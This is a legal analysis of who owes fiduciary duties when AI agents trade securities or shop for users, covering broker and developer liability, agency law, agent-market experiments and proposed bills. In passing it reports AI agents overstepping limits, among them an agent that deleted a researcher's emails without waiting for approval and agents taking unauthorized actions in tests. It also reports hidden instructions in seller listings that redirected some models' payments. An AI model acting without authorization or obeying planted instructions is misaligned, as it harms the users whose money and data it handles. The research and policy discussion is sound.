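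The argument is less convincing for the built-in agents. Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, repeats that the company does not control or recommend the agents. But Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which the company wrote for employees testing the product before its release, calls the agent a "first-party experience" and says that Robinhood operates the tools, skills and interface around another company's model. It also says that the agent personalizes its behavior using a memory of the user's holdings and earlier conversations. These terms do not govern customers, and they too deny that the agent makes recommendations, but they are evidence of how Robinhood built the product. If such an agent reviews a customer's portfolio and suggests three stocks to buy, it closely resembles the tool in the 2001 notice. A broker that puts another company's model inside its own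 app would also struggle to argue that the model's output is somebody else's communication.

Axios' *Public launches AI-powered brokerage* (2025) reports that almost half of the conversations with Public's AI research assistant were followed by a transaction within 24 hours. People who already plan to trade are likely to do research first, so the assistant did not necessarily cause those trades. But a broker with such figures would struggle to argue that nobody acts on its AI's output.

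A broker could also become an investment adviser, whose duty lasts longer than a single recommendation. The Advisers Act excludes brokers only if their advice is "solely incidental" to their brokerage business and they receive no special compensation for it. According to Inskip, chatting with a Robinhood agent draws on a prepaid balance that starts with a free amount. If the agent's answers are advice, a regulator could call those payments special compensation. Robinhood would presumably answer that it is charging for computing.

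These accounts are hard to place because a broker's duty depends on who has discretion over the trades. In *de Kwiatkowski v. Bear, Stearns & Co.* (2002), the Second Circuit reversed a $111.5 million jury award to a currency speculator, holding that a broker ordinarily has no continuing duty to advise or warn a customer who makes his own trading decisions. A broker with discretion to trade for the customer owes much more. Robinhood classifies agentic accounts as self-directed, which places them under the narrower duty. But courts keep that duty narrow because the customer is deciding, and a customer who asks an agent to find promising semiconductor companies has not decided to buy any of them. The broker has not decided either, so in practice the discretion lies with the software, which cannot owe a duty to anyone.

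Even when a broker makes no recommendation, it must seek the best reasonably available terms for customers' orders and supervise its own business. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must also have controls that reject obviously erroneous orders, such as duplicates or orders far outside normal sizes. These controls might stop an agent that tries to buy 100,000 shares instead of 100, but they would not stop it from buying 100 shares of an unsuitable company. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA flagged agents that act without human validation as an emerging risk for its member firms, according to Finder.

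### The developer

The company that supplies the model has the most influence over how the agent chooses investments. Whether it owes a fiduciary duty depends mainly on whether it meets the Advisers Act's definition of an investment adviser. The definition covers anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them. Section 206 applies even to advisers that should have registered but did not, so a developer that meets the definition could not avoid the federal duty by not registering.

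A model that tells a user to sell one fund and buy another easily satisfies the advice element. The compensation element is also easy to satisfy, at least for paid services. In a 1987 interpretation, the SEC's staff said compensation includes any economic benefit, even without a separate fee for the advice. A $20 monthly subscription would probably count even if the subscriber mostly uses the model for other things.

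Whether a developer is in the business of advising is more open to dispute. The staff looked at whether someone claims to be an adviser, charges for investment advice, or gives specific advice more than rarely. A developer could argue that it sells a general-purpose system and customers decide how to use it. A telephone company does not become an investment adviser when brokers give advice over its lines, but its lines only carry the advice, while an AI system composes it. The argument is also weaker once the developer markets the system for personal finance, as OpenAI began to do in May 2026.

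A developer might instead rely on the Advisers Act's exclusion for publishers. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the SEC tried to stop Christopher Lowe from continuing to publish investment newsletters. He had lost his registration as an adviser after several convictions, including one for misappropriating a client's money. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Lowe because the Act excludes the publisher of a "bona fide" financial publication "of general and regular circulation." It reasoned that Congress had mainly wanted to regulate personalized advice, and that the newsletters were presumably outside the statute as long as they remained entirely impersonal and did not lead to the kind of fiduciary relationship that advisers have with clients.

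An AI agent's output meets almost none of these conditions. Unlike a newsletter, which sends every subscriber the same text, an agent with access to a brokerage account writes for one person and can consider her holdings, debts and plans. It responds whenever she asks or the market moves, so its output has no regular circulation. The exclusion fits better when a chatbot gives everyone roughly the same explanation of how bond funds work.

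An agent that also places the trades is even less like a publisher. In 2006, the SEC settled with Weiss Research, a newsletter publisher. Some subscribers had arranged for brokers to carry out its recommendations automatically, and the SEC treated Weiss as an unregistered investment adviser even though every subscriber got the same recommendations. An agent that selects investments for one person and buys them itself seems a clearer case. But the settlement is not a court precedent, and Weiss was unquestionably in the business of picking investments.

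The statute can cover a service that has no human adviser, since robo-advisers already register and owe the full duty. They differ from general-purpose AI developers mainly in offering portfolio management as their product. The statute's definition of an adviser is therefore most likely to cover a company that sells a ready-made trading agent, and less likely to cover a developer whose model a customer has connected to her broker by pasting in a web address. Developers that promote finance features or set up the broker's connection themselves fall between these two cases.

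Three justices in *Lowe* would have decided the case on free-speech grounds instead, and a developer could also raise a First Amendment defense. Justice White, writing for the three, distinguished speech to the public from the work of someone who takes a client's affairs "personally in hand" and exercises judgment for that client, which suggests a limit to that defense. Buying shares with a customer's money is much closer to acting for a client than to speaking to the public.

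No court appears to have applied the adviser definition to the developer of a general-purpose AI agent. Some scholars would avoid this question with new rules that make developers fiduciaries, but under existing law a developer's status depends on what it offers and how it describes that offering.

### The user

If the software cannot owe a duty, the broker has recommended nothing, and the developer is not an adviser, only the user is left to bear responsibility for the agent's decisions. The brokers' contracts also place it on the user. Robinhood tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours" when an agent places their orders, and Public makes its customers responsible for judging whether an agent remains suitable as their circumstances change.

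A customer can reasonably bear some of the responsibility for what her agent does. She decides how much money to put into the account, whether to require approvals and what to ask for. If she tells the agent to gamble on one small company and it does, she has little cause to complain.

She has much less control over how the agent interprets her instructions. One of Robinhood's sample instructions tells the agent to buy $100 worth of a made-up company, ROAR, whenever its share price drops by at least 2 percent within a day. Suppose the price falls by 2 percent at the opening and stays there. The customer probably expects one purchase. An agent that checks the price every minute and buys each time it is still down would try to make 390 purchases in a normal trading day, for a total of $39,000. The money in the separate account would limit the damage, and the notifications might alert her after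 the first few trades, though she might miss them if she is in a meeting.

Making the user responsible for the agent leaves her without a fiduciary, because she owes herself no duty and nobody else has to consider whether the agent suits her. But an adviser who connects an agent to a client's account still owes that client the full duty of care, and a trustee who does the same for a trust still owes it to the beneficiaries. The lack of protection is greatest for ordinary investors acting alone, who are least able to assess the agent.

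### What scholars take from agency law

Legal scholars have looked to agency law because it deals with a familiar version of this problem, in which someone relies on a helper who knows more and is hard to monitor. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the law professor Noam Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify three difficulties: an AI agent may have information its user lacks, may have wide discretion, and may not be loyal to the user.

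Kolt thinks the usual remedies for these difficulties will work poorly. Employers can pay people for good results, watch them, and sue or dismiss them for misconduct. A commission does not motivate software as it does a stockbroker. An agent is hard to monitor when nobody can interpret its decisions and it makes them faster than a person can follow. Punishment has no obvious effect on a program. Kolt therefore argues for new technical and legal infrastructure that would make agents' activities visible and allocate liability for them. His analysis is better at explaining why the user needs protection than at identifying whom the user can sue now.

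The computer scientist Mark Riedl and the law professor Deven Desai reach mixed conclusions in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), but they find that law and AI research closely match on incomplete instructions. A human agent has implied authority to do what the principal would reasonably want, even if the principal did not say so. AI researchers work on much the same problem when they try to make a system follow a person's intentions and not merely her words. Under the legal standard, the ROAR instruction would authorize one purchase a day if a reasonable agent would understand it that way.

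AI agents differ from human agents in loyalty and in their dealings with third parties. Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have paid too little attention to both, although they are central to agency law. The law forbids a human buying agent from secretly taking a commission from the seller. An AI shopping agent could favor certain sellers because of its training, its developer's business deals or text on the sellers' own pages, and the user might never find out. The seller may not know whether it is dealing with a person or a program, or how much authority the program has.

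The analogy is also weak when an agent exceeds its authority. A human agent may then have to compensate the principal, the third party or both. Software cannot compensate anyone, so the user or the third party bears the loss, even if neither was at fault, unless the developer has a duty of its own. If the user gave the agent her login or card number, a court will probably find that the seller could rely on the agent, so the user will usually bear the loss.

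### Agents that shop, book and negotiate

No adviser statute applies when an AI agent buys shoes or books a hotel. Robinhood launched a virtual credit card for such purchases alongside its trading service. Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* describes a setting that requires the customer to approve each purchase and another that limits monthly spending.

Contracts that an AI agent makes for a user are normally valid. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which every US state except New York has adopted, provides that electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. The federal *E-SIGN Act* (2000) prevents anyone from rejecting a contract only because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The uniform act's drafters regarded an electronic agent as a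 tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

Under the uniform act, someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's automated website can cancel the order if the site gave her no chance to correct the error, she reports it promptly, and she returns the goods without having benefited from them. But this right covers errors made by an individual. If her AI agent mistakenly orders 11 pairs of shoes, she probably cannot use it and must rely on the general law of mistake or the shop's returns policy.

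Courts have found the law of mistake hard to apply to software. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange caused automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held that this broke its contract. The majority looked at what the programmer of the profiting party's trading software knew to decide whether that party had known of the other side's mistake. That worked because the program always did the same thing with the same input. Nobody writes comparable rules for a language model, so a court would have to decide whether to look at the developer's knowledge, the user's, or neither.

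Payment law may not help either. US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. A customer who gave an agent her card number and told it to shop would struggle to show that a purchase was unauthorized just because the agent chose badly. A monthly spending limit set in advance protects her more reliably.

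In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known decision about a company's own AI, a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information from its website's chatbot. The chatbot had told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a ticket at full price and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Another page of the website explained that the airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission." The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

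*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that binds no other court, but it is consistent with the older view that a business cannot escape liability by blaming its computer. By the same reasoning, if a company that uses an AI system is responsible for what it tells customers, a traveler may be responsible when her own AI agent books a nonrefundable room for the wrong month. She could recover from the hotel if its chatbot had misled her agent, or perhaps from the developer if it had made false promises about the product. Otherwise she is responsible for the mistake, although she is no better able than Air Canada's passenger to tell when an AI system is wrong.

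A later US ruling suggests one way the supplier of an AI system might be held liable. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a job applicant alleged that screening software sold by Workday discriminated against him when he applied to many employers. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. A federal judge in California allowed the claim to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed it their traditional task of rejecting candidates. The judge contrasted this with supplying a spreadsheet. The theory treats Workday, rather than its software, as the agent, so it does not make the software a legal person.

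The court ruled early in the case and was interpreting anti-discrimination statutes, under which an agent can be liable to the people it harms. It did not decide what Workday owed the employers who had hired it. An investor would need a court to go further and find that a developer whose model chooses her shares has agreed to act for her. Most developers would deny this in their terms, so her claim would depend heavily on what the developer had promised the AI agent would do.

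## What care would require of an AI agent's supplier

When an AI agent chooses badly for an ordinary customer, existing law may leave her with no fiduciary to hold responsible. Some scholars therefore want to make the agent's supplier a fiduciary. The supplier is the company that controls how the agent behaves, which may be the model's developer or a firm that builds a product on someone else's model.

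### From personal data to AI assistants

The proposal grew out of an argument about personal data. In 2016, the law professor Jack Balkin suggested treating digital service providers as "information fiduciaries." Supporters of such duties point out that users can hardly protect themselves by contract, since most people accept online terms without reading them. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen published a critique in 2019. The philosopher Lange summarizes the objections in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026): the conflict of interest is built into the platforms' business, the duty would be hard to enforce at the platforms' scale, and the fiduciary label might crowd out stronger measures.

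Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, offer a partial reply to this objection. Company directors owe duties to shareholders but must still obey the law, so a statutory duty to users would limit what they may do for profit, just as other laws do. Directors could therefore comply with it without breaching their duties to shareholders. The reply does not settle whether a company that earns its money from users' attention would comply in practice.

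Lange makes a narrower argument, about AI assistants that people return to over weeks or months. It starts from the developer's control over how the assistant behaves and what information it keeps, either of which the developer can change after the user has come to depend on the assistant. The user is vulnerable to these decisions because she cannot see the training data or the test results. She can change her settings, hold back information or leave, but none of this protects her from a decision made for reasons unrelated to her welfare. Her reliance also grows with time. An agent that has booked a family's travel for a year has stored details such as a nut allergy and the grandmother's wheelchair, and the family would have to supply them again to a new agent.

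Lange accepts that control over another person's important interests is not enough to make someone a fiduciary, since employers have such control over their employees. The developer must also have undertaken, expressly or by implication, to act in the user's interest, and the user must reasonably rely on that. Lange finds the undertaking in the design of the product. By building an assistant to seem attentive and concerned for the user, the developer invites her to rely on it, and on this view is bound even if the contract disclaims the undertaking. The undertaking is stronger if the assistant is built for sensitive advice or long-term use, or if it encourages users to disclose a lot. Once it is strong enough, the developer owes loyalty, care, good faith and candor.

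The duty of care includes a duty to investigate. Lange holds that a developer who could detect a pattern of accumulating harm and does not look for it has breached the duty, even if nobody could have prevented the harm. In its compliance finding, the SEC similarly faulted AXA Rosenberg for having no adequate procedures for discovering its own coding error.

However, this duty covers only what a developer could reasonably learn, so it gives no guidance on failures that nobody can find. For the equivalent problem in loyalty, Lange requires a developer to eliminate a conflict of interest, neutralize it if elimination is impossible, or else stop the conflicted activity. The same sequence would suit care. A supplier that cannot find out when its agent fails would have to limit the damage a failure could do or, if that were also impossible, keep the agent away from the task.

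### Whether users notice a bad agent

Lange's claim that users cannot protect themselves is partly empirical, and Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes close to testing it. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received a $100 budget and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then haggled over more than 500 items without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. One of the all-Opus runs was real. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in their belongings and exchanged them.

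Participants with Haiku, the weaker model, got worse results than those with Opus. Opus users completed about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was $20.05, so each difference was roughly an eighth of the price. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

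The participants barely noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. These people saw all four sets of results, while a real customer sees only the deal her agent made and would be even less likely to notice.

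Instructions did not help much either. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on whether their items sold or, after allowing for their higher asking prices, on how much they sold for. Buyers who gave this instruction did not pay less. In this market, the supplier's choice of model mattered more than the user's instructions. Anthropic cites other research in which instructions did affect agents' performance, so the question is still open.

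The experiment was small, and the participants were volunteers from the company that made the agents, trading with colleagues. It was also a friendly market. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied a harsher one at Microsoft, using invented customers and businesses. In the larger version, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents that represented restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The researchers scored a purchase as

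utility = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the business met every requirement and 0 if it missed any. They set the value at twice the usual price of the items. If a meal usually costs $15, an agent that buys a suitable one for $12 scores 30 − 12 = 18, and an agent that pays $12 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating scores −12.

When the researchers gave agents the three best-matching businesses, the best models came close to the highest possible total utility for customers. When agents had to search for themselves, increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced that total by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found.

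The agents also tended to take the first offer. They accepted the first proposal 60 to 100 percent of the time and the third almost never, which usually gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even in the least biased result, GPT-4.1 accepted the first contractor's offer 60 percent of the time and the third's 13.3 percent. Taking the first offer may not matter much when an agent orders lunch, but a homeowner who needs a new roof would expect her agent to compare quotes.

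Some businesses in the experiment cheated by claiming fake awards, inventing reviews, or hiding instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. The hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small downloadable models to send every payment to the cheating business.

These models are at least a year old, and later ones may do better. The customers were simulated, so the study cannot show whether people would have noticed. But Bansal and colleagues point out that the losses came from agents' mistakes, not from misaligned incentives. A supplier with no conflict of interest could sell such an agent, so a duty of loyalty alone would not protect the user.

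### Whether a product can make a promise

Lange's account depends heavily on the idea that a developer can give an undertaking through a product's design. Many sellers are attentive and say they care about the customer. In *Hopcraft*, even the car dealer's written promise did not make the dealer a fiduciary, so an advertisement or a warm tone is weak evidence of such an undertaking by itself.

But the dealer was on the other side of the sale. A shopping agent deals with sellers on the customer's behalf and spends her money, so it acts as a buyer's representative. The supplier's acceptance of authority to act for her is therefore a better basis for the duty. Marketing can help show how much authority the supplier invited her to hand over.

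This basis would also cover brief tasks. Lange's test favors long relationships and may leave out an agent that someone uses for a single afternoon to buy a $15,000 used car. The buyer has disclosed little and formed no attachment, but could lose far more than someone who has chatted with a companion app for a year.

Pension law already works roughly this way. *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), an essay by the law firm ZwillGen, points out that under ERISA, a service provider becomes a fiduciary to the extent that it has discretionary control over a plan's assets or gives investment advice for a fee, even if it has no direct relationship with each saver. A supplier might object that the software exercises the discretion, following the user's instructions. Project Deal is some evidence against this, because the choice of model affected prices and the users' bargaining instructions apparently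 did not.

Scholars also disagree about whether a contract can remove the duty. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1993 that fiduciary duties are default contract terms, the ones both sides would have chosen if they had bargained over them. If so, suppliers could presumably exclude them in their terms of service. Lange notes the dispute without settling it. A legislature would probably have to settle it for consumer agents, because a duty that a supplier can remove with a standard clause would protect very few people.

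### Loyalty to millions of users

A supplier may have millions of users, and their interests sometimes conflict. Trustees with several beneficiaries and company directors who answer to different classes of shareholder already face this problem. Benthall and Shekman explain that these fiduciaries owe a duty of impartiality, which means they do not have to treat everyone equally but must not let self-interest or favoritism affect how they balance people's interests.

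Most tasks create no conflict between users, because one user's hotel booking takes nothing from another's. Conflicts arise when two users want the same apartment, or when one supplier's agents represent both the buyer and the seller, as Claude agents did in every Project Deal sale. When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. The items were not identical, so part of the gap may be due to the items rather than the models. Still, a company that charges more for a stronger bargaining agent is partly selling one customer an advantage over another.

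Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work. *Designing Loyalty*, an issue brief from Stanford University (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), offers one workable answer. It proposes that developers and deployers owe loyalty "within the scope of the delegated task." A supplier could then bargain for both a buyer and a seller if it kept their information separate, told both that it was acting for the other, and applied the same rules to each. It could also offer a cheaper model if it explained what that model does worse. It could not let a seller pay to have buyers' agents bargain less hard on price.

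The supplier's own interests are a greater danger to a customer than the interests of other users. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy from competing websites. Amazon has an incentive to keep customers in its app and could steer them toward its advertisers, and it does not tell them how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives. They argue that disclosure would help only a little, because the customer may never see the options the agent passed over.

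### Watching users in order to protect them

A supplier can detect failures that no single user could. Suppose an agent overpays by $2.45 on average, and prices for comparable goods have a standard deviation of $10. Over nine purchases, the average varies by about $3.30 through chance alone, enough to hide the overpayment. Over 10,000 purchases, it varies by only about 10 cents, so the overpayment is obvious.

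But to look for such patterns, the supplier has to keep records of what people do. Lange acknowledges that the duty to know is also a form of power over the user. Lange would accept a system designed so that the developer cannot see users' conversations if the reason is privacy, but would treat the design as a breach if the reason is to avoid learning about harm. A company may well have both reasons. Lange wants developers to document their reasons, and reviewers with no commercial ties to examine any claim that monitoring is infeasible and publish their findings.

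How much user data a supplier has to see depends on the harm it is trying to detect. Lange is largely concerned with users who become dependent on an assistant or lose touch with reality, and detecting that may require reading months of intimate conversation. The supplier of a buying agent could learn a great deal from the item, the price, the other offers and the order in which they arrived, without needing the user's name or her reasons for buying. It could also test the agent with invented customers before release, which requires no personal data.

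Such limited records would miss some mistakes. One Project Deal participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, and a price comparison would not reveal that mistake. The supplier would have to rely on the user to report it, so complaints should reach the people who test the agent.

Lange leaves aside open-weight models that people download and run themselves. The argument depends on continuing control, and the developer of such a model has little of it after release because it cannot monitor the model, update it or switch it off. Yet small models of this kind were among the easiest to manipulate in the Microsoft experiment. A limited duty could still make sense, because the developer controls the model until release and could test it and publish its weaknesses. If another company turns the model into a hosted shopping service, that company has continuing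 control and should owe the full duty.

### What a careful supplier would do

Benthall and Shekman set out six steps for designing or auditing a system that must meet fiduciary duties. The last column of the table applies them to an invented travel agent.

| Step | What the designer asks | For an agent that books a family's travel |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What setting will the system work in, and what are its rules? | Travel sales, with their cancellation and payment terms |
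| Identification | Who are the principals? | The travelers, not the hotels or advertisers |
| Assessment | How will the designer determine their interests? | From total cost, dates, refund rights and needs such as wheelchair access |
| Aggregation | How will the system combine several people's interests? | By a set rule for when one parent wants comfort and the other wants to save |
| Loyalty | Does the system serve those interests? | Commissions do not affect which hotels it picks |
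| Care | How much prudence does the context call for? | More checking for a $6,000 nonrefundable trip than for a bus ticket |

The assessment step is easy to get wrong. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, imagines an investor who tells an AI adviser to maximize her wealth for retirement. The adviser takes enormous risks because they raise her expected wealth, although she wanted a comfortable old age. Benthall and Shekman similarly argue that a fiduciary system should serve the user's best interests where her instructions are incomplete.

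They warn that following their steps would be "necessary at best, and never sufficient" for complying with the law. The steps also mostly concern design, and an agent needs further precautions once it handles real money.

A supplier should test the job the user will hand over, under conditions where agents are known to fail. For a shopping agent, that means putting the best offer third, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100, and planting fake awards and hidden instructions. If the agent keeps taking the first offer, the supplier could make it collect three quotes before choosing. Tests cannot rule out rare failures, so the supplier also needs ways to contain them.

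**Limits on money and authority.** In the Microsoft experiment, the model Qwen3-14b sometimes made excessive purchases with no sign of choosing between them. A cap of $200 per purchase and $500 per month would limit the damage whatever the cause, even one nobody had thought to test. The payment system should enforce the cap, because an agent can ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute report that agents took unauthorized actions in 19 of 122 test cases.

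**Confirmation before irreversible acts.** In February 2026, according to the same brief, a security researcher at Meta told her agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted them without waiting. The supplier therefore has to make the agent unable to carry out such an act until the user approves it. Where possible, the supplier can make the act reversible instead. Benthall and Shekman cite an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a while in case the user erased them by accident.

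Confirmation catches some mistakes much better than others. The owner of the snowboard would surely have refused a second one. But the owner of the folding bike might easily have approved a sale at $38, because the screen would not have shown that another agent could get $65. A useful confirmation screen would show the other offers and recent prices for similar items. The reviewer also needs time to read it. ZwillGen imagines one adviser supervising 10,000 AI-managed accounts, which leaves less than three seconds for each over an eight-hour day.

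After release, the supplier should compare the prices its agents get with those available elsewhere, broken down by task and type of user. It should decide in advance what result would make it restrict an agent, so that customers don't keep losing money while it debates what to do.

**Notice of changes.** Lange would require advance notice of material changes, with reasons and time to leave. The most important change for a bargaining agent may be one the user cannot detect. A supplier could cut costs by moving users from a model like Opus to one like Haiku, and Project Deal suggests that few would notice that their deals were worse. Lange adds that a developer should not reshape an assistant to fit the developer's own idea of what is good for users. A supplier that wanted its agent to stop booking expensive restaurants ought to offer that as a setting.

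The supplier should give users a way to stop the agent, but disconnecting it may not cancel what it has already started. If a user stops it after it has bought the flights but before it has booked a hotel, she needs a list of what it has done, what is still pending and what she can cancel. The supplier should also test what happens when a user stops the agent, including during a payment.

These precautions have drawbacks. An agent that waits for three quotes may lose a bargain to a faster buyer, and one that keeps asking for permission saves its user little time. People may also start approving requests without reading them. Under a reasonable standard of care, an agent could therefore buy groceries within a small budget on its own but would have to take many more precautions before selling someone's shares.

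### Bills that would impose these duties

Few lawmakers have proposed anything like this. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Fryc, 2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills in US states in 2026. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the usual requirements into six groups, including transparency, age checks and data protection, but none is loyalty to the user. One exception is a North Carolina bill from 2025, SB 624, which Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* lists under the heading "Duty of Loyalty."

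The closest federal proposal is Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate discussion draft. The Office of Sen. Warner (2026) released it in June to collect comments before formally introducing it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) was calling it S. 5051 by July, but Genasci Smith and colleagues still described it as a discussion draft in August.

The draft would let users appoint AI agents to act for them on online platforms with more than 50 million US customers. Suppliers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. An agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, and it would have to use the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position. It would also have to keep real-time records for the user and get her express permission before passing her authority to another company's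 system. The user could revoke the agent's access. No contract or consent could waive these duties, so the draft would resolve the dispute over default terms in the user's favor.

The duty of care would do more to address the failures in the Microsoft experiment than the "duty of loyalty" that a summary from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) emphasizes. It is a modest standard compared with pension law, which requires the prudence of someone familiar with the subject. Still, an ordinarily prudent person who might accept the first offer for a taco would probably get a second quote for a roof.

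The draft places the duties on the agent, which it defines as software, and software cannot pay a fine. The supplier must take "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply, and is responsible for their violations when these form "a pattern or practice." If a supplier had taken reasonable measures and its agent then made one ruinous purchase, the user might have no one to hold responsible. The draft also forbids an agent to manage a financial account in a way that will cause "any reasonably foreseeable harm," although any trading agent will foreseeably lose money at times.

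The draft's privacy rules may also hinder monitoring, because an agent could use personal data only as reasonably necessary for the services the user has delegated. A supplier could argue that checking for overpayment is part of a careful service, but the draft does not say so. The draft also defines a supplier to include someone who runs an agent only for herself, so a person who downloads a model to do her shopping on Amazon would apparently have to register with the FTC and ensure that the software acts loyally toward her.

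The July 9 text of Representative Valerie Foushee's U.S. House bill, the *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), would forbid chatbot providers from implying that their output is equivalent to that of a certified financial fiduciary or planner. It would also require them to assess every month risks such as emotional dependence. A user injured through using a chatbot could recover her actual damages even if the provider had "exercised all reasonable care."

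That rule would cover the failures that a duty of care handles worst, those caused by faults nobody could have discovered. A careful supplier has not breached its duty in such a case, so the user bears the loss. The House bill would shift that loss to the supplier. Suppliers might respond by charging more or by keeping their agents away from risky tasks, which could be the right result when they cannot assess a task's failures. The user would still have to prove that the chatbot caused her loss.

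## Disclosure, disclaimers and proof of loss

An adviser who cannot tell when an AI system fails might respond by warning the client in writing and having her accept the risk. Securities law gives such agreements some effect, but less than many firms would like. Even a client who has kept all her rights may be unable to prove that her adviser's carelessness cost her money.

### Whether a client can consent to an untested system

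Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation, an adviser and a client may agree on what the adviser will do. They can, for example, limit the job to a bond portfolio with set ranges for credit quality and maturity, or agree that the adviser will not offer certain kinds of investment. They cannot agree that the adviser is not a fiduciary, that the client waives all conflicts of interest, or that she waives any specific obligation under the Advisers Act. This applies even to sophisticated clients, because section 215(a) voids any term that binds a person to waive compliance with the Act.

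The SEC supports this line with a passage from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. A broad release may not reflect an informed judgment, because the person signing it cannot foresee how the other side will use it. Someone who consents to a specific transaction has "a focused opportunity to assess risks." The passage concerns disloyalty, but the reasoning also applies to the duty of care. A client who signs an agreement stating that the firm "may use AI tools" has not assessed the risks of those tools.

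Suppose an adviser tells a client with $600,000 that she could put $5,000 into an account run by a new AI system. He explains that nobody at the firm has tested the system, that it cannot borrow, and that she could lose all $5,000. The client is curious and agrees. The adviser knows almost nothing about the system, but he knows the most she can lose. Since she wants to try it and can afford the loss, he could reasonably believe that the advice serves her objectives.

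The same conversation would not justify putting the whole $600,000 into the system. She needs that money to live on, and her signature gives the adviser no reason to believe that an unevaluated system will provide for her. Consent can change a client's goals, and so what advice would suit her, but the adviser still needs a basis for that advice.

The duty restricts what the adviser may recommend. An adult client is still free to gamble her savings, and she can open the account herself or instruct her adviser to do it.

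The SEC requires a disclosure to put the client in a position to understand it, but the adviser does not have to prove that she did. She may consent implicitly by staying with the firm, though the adviser may not rely on her consent if he knew, or should have known, that she did not understand what she was agreeing to. Some conflicts of interest, the SEC recognizes, are too complex to explain to retail clients, and the adviser must then eliminate the conflict or reduce it until he can explain what remains. A firm could treat an AI system the same way, limiting what the system does until the firm can describe the remaining risk in a few sentences.

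### Hedge clauses

A hedge clause is a contract term that an adviser uses to try to limit its liability to a client. Some hedge clauses purport to excuse conduct for which the client has a claim that she cannot legally waive. In 2019 the SEC wrote that there are "few (if any)" circumstances in which an adviser could properly use such a clause with a retail client. The SEC is concerned that the client will read the clause after a loss, conclude that she has no case, and never call a lawyer.

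The SEC's *In the Matter of FamilyWealth Advisers, LLC and FamilyWealth Asset Management, LLC* (2026) shows how little the fine print helps. The two affiliated firms managed about $527 million, mostly for retail investors. Their client agreements limited the firms' liability to serious misconduct such as gross negligence and bad faith. Until the spring of 2024, another clause required clients to compensate the firms for losses caused by the firms' own negligence or willful misconduct. The agreements also contained a savings clause, which preserved any rights the client had under federal or state securities law.

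The SEC found that the language as a whole "may mislead" clients into not exercising their rights, and that using it violated section 206(2), which requires only negligence. One firm's compliance manual stated that the firm's agreements contained no hedge clauses. The SEC did not contend that the clauses had actually misled any client, according to McDermott's *SEC targets investment advisory agreements with latest settlement*. The firms settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid a combined $150,000, as Akin's *Hedge Clauses in Focus* reports.

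The SEC had taken the same view of savings clauses under its previous leadership. ClearPath Capital Partners, which settled with the SEC in September 2024, had used hedge clauses that made exceptions for gross negligence, willful malfeasance and violations of applicable law, and that included a sentence preserving clients' securities-law rights. Carlton Fields' *Investment Adviser Hedge Clauses* calls this language "arguably balanced and transparent," but the SEC still found it inconsistent with fiduciary duty.

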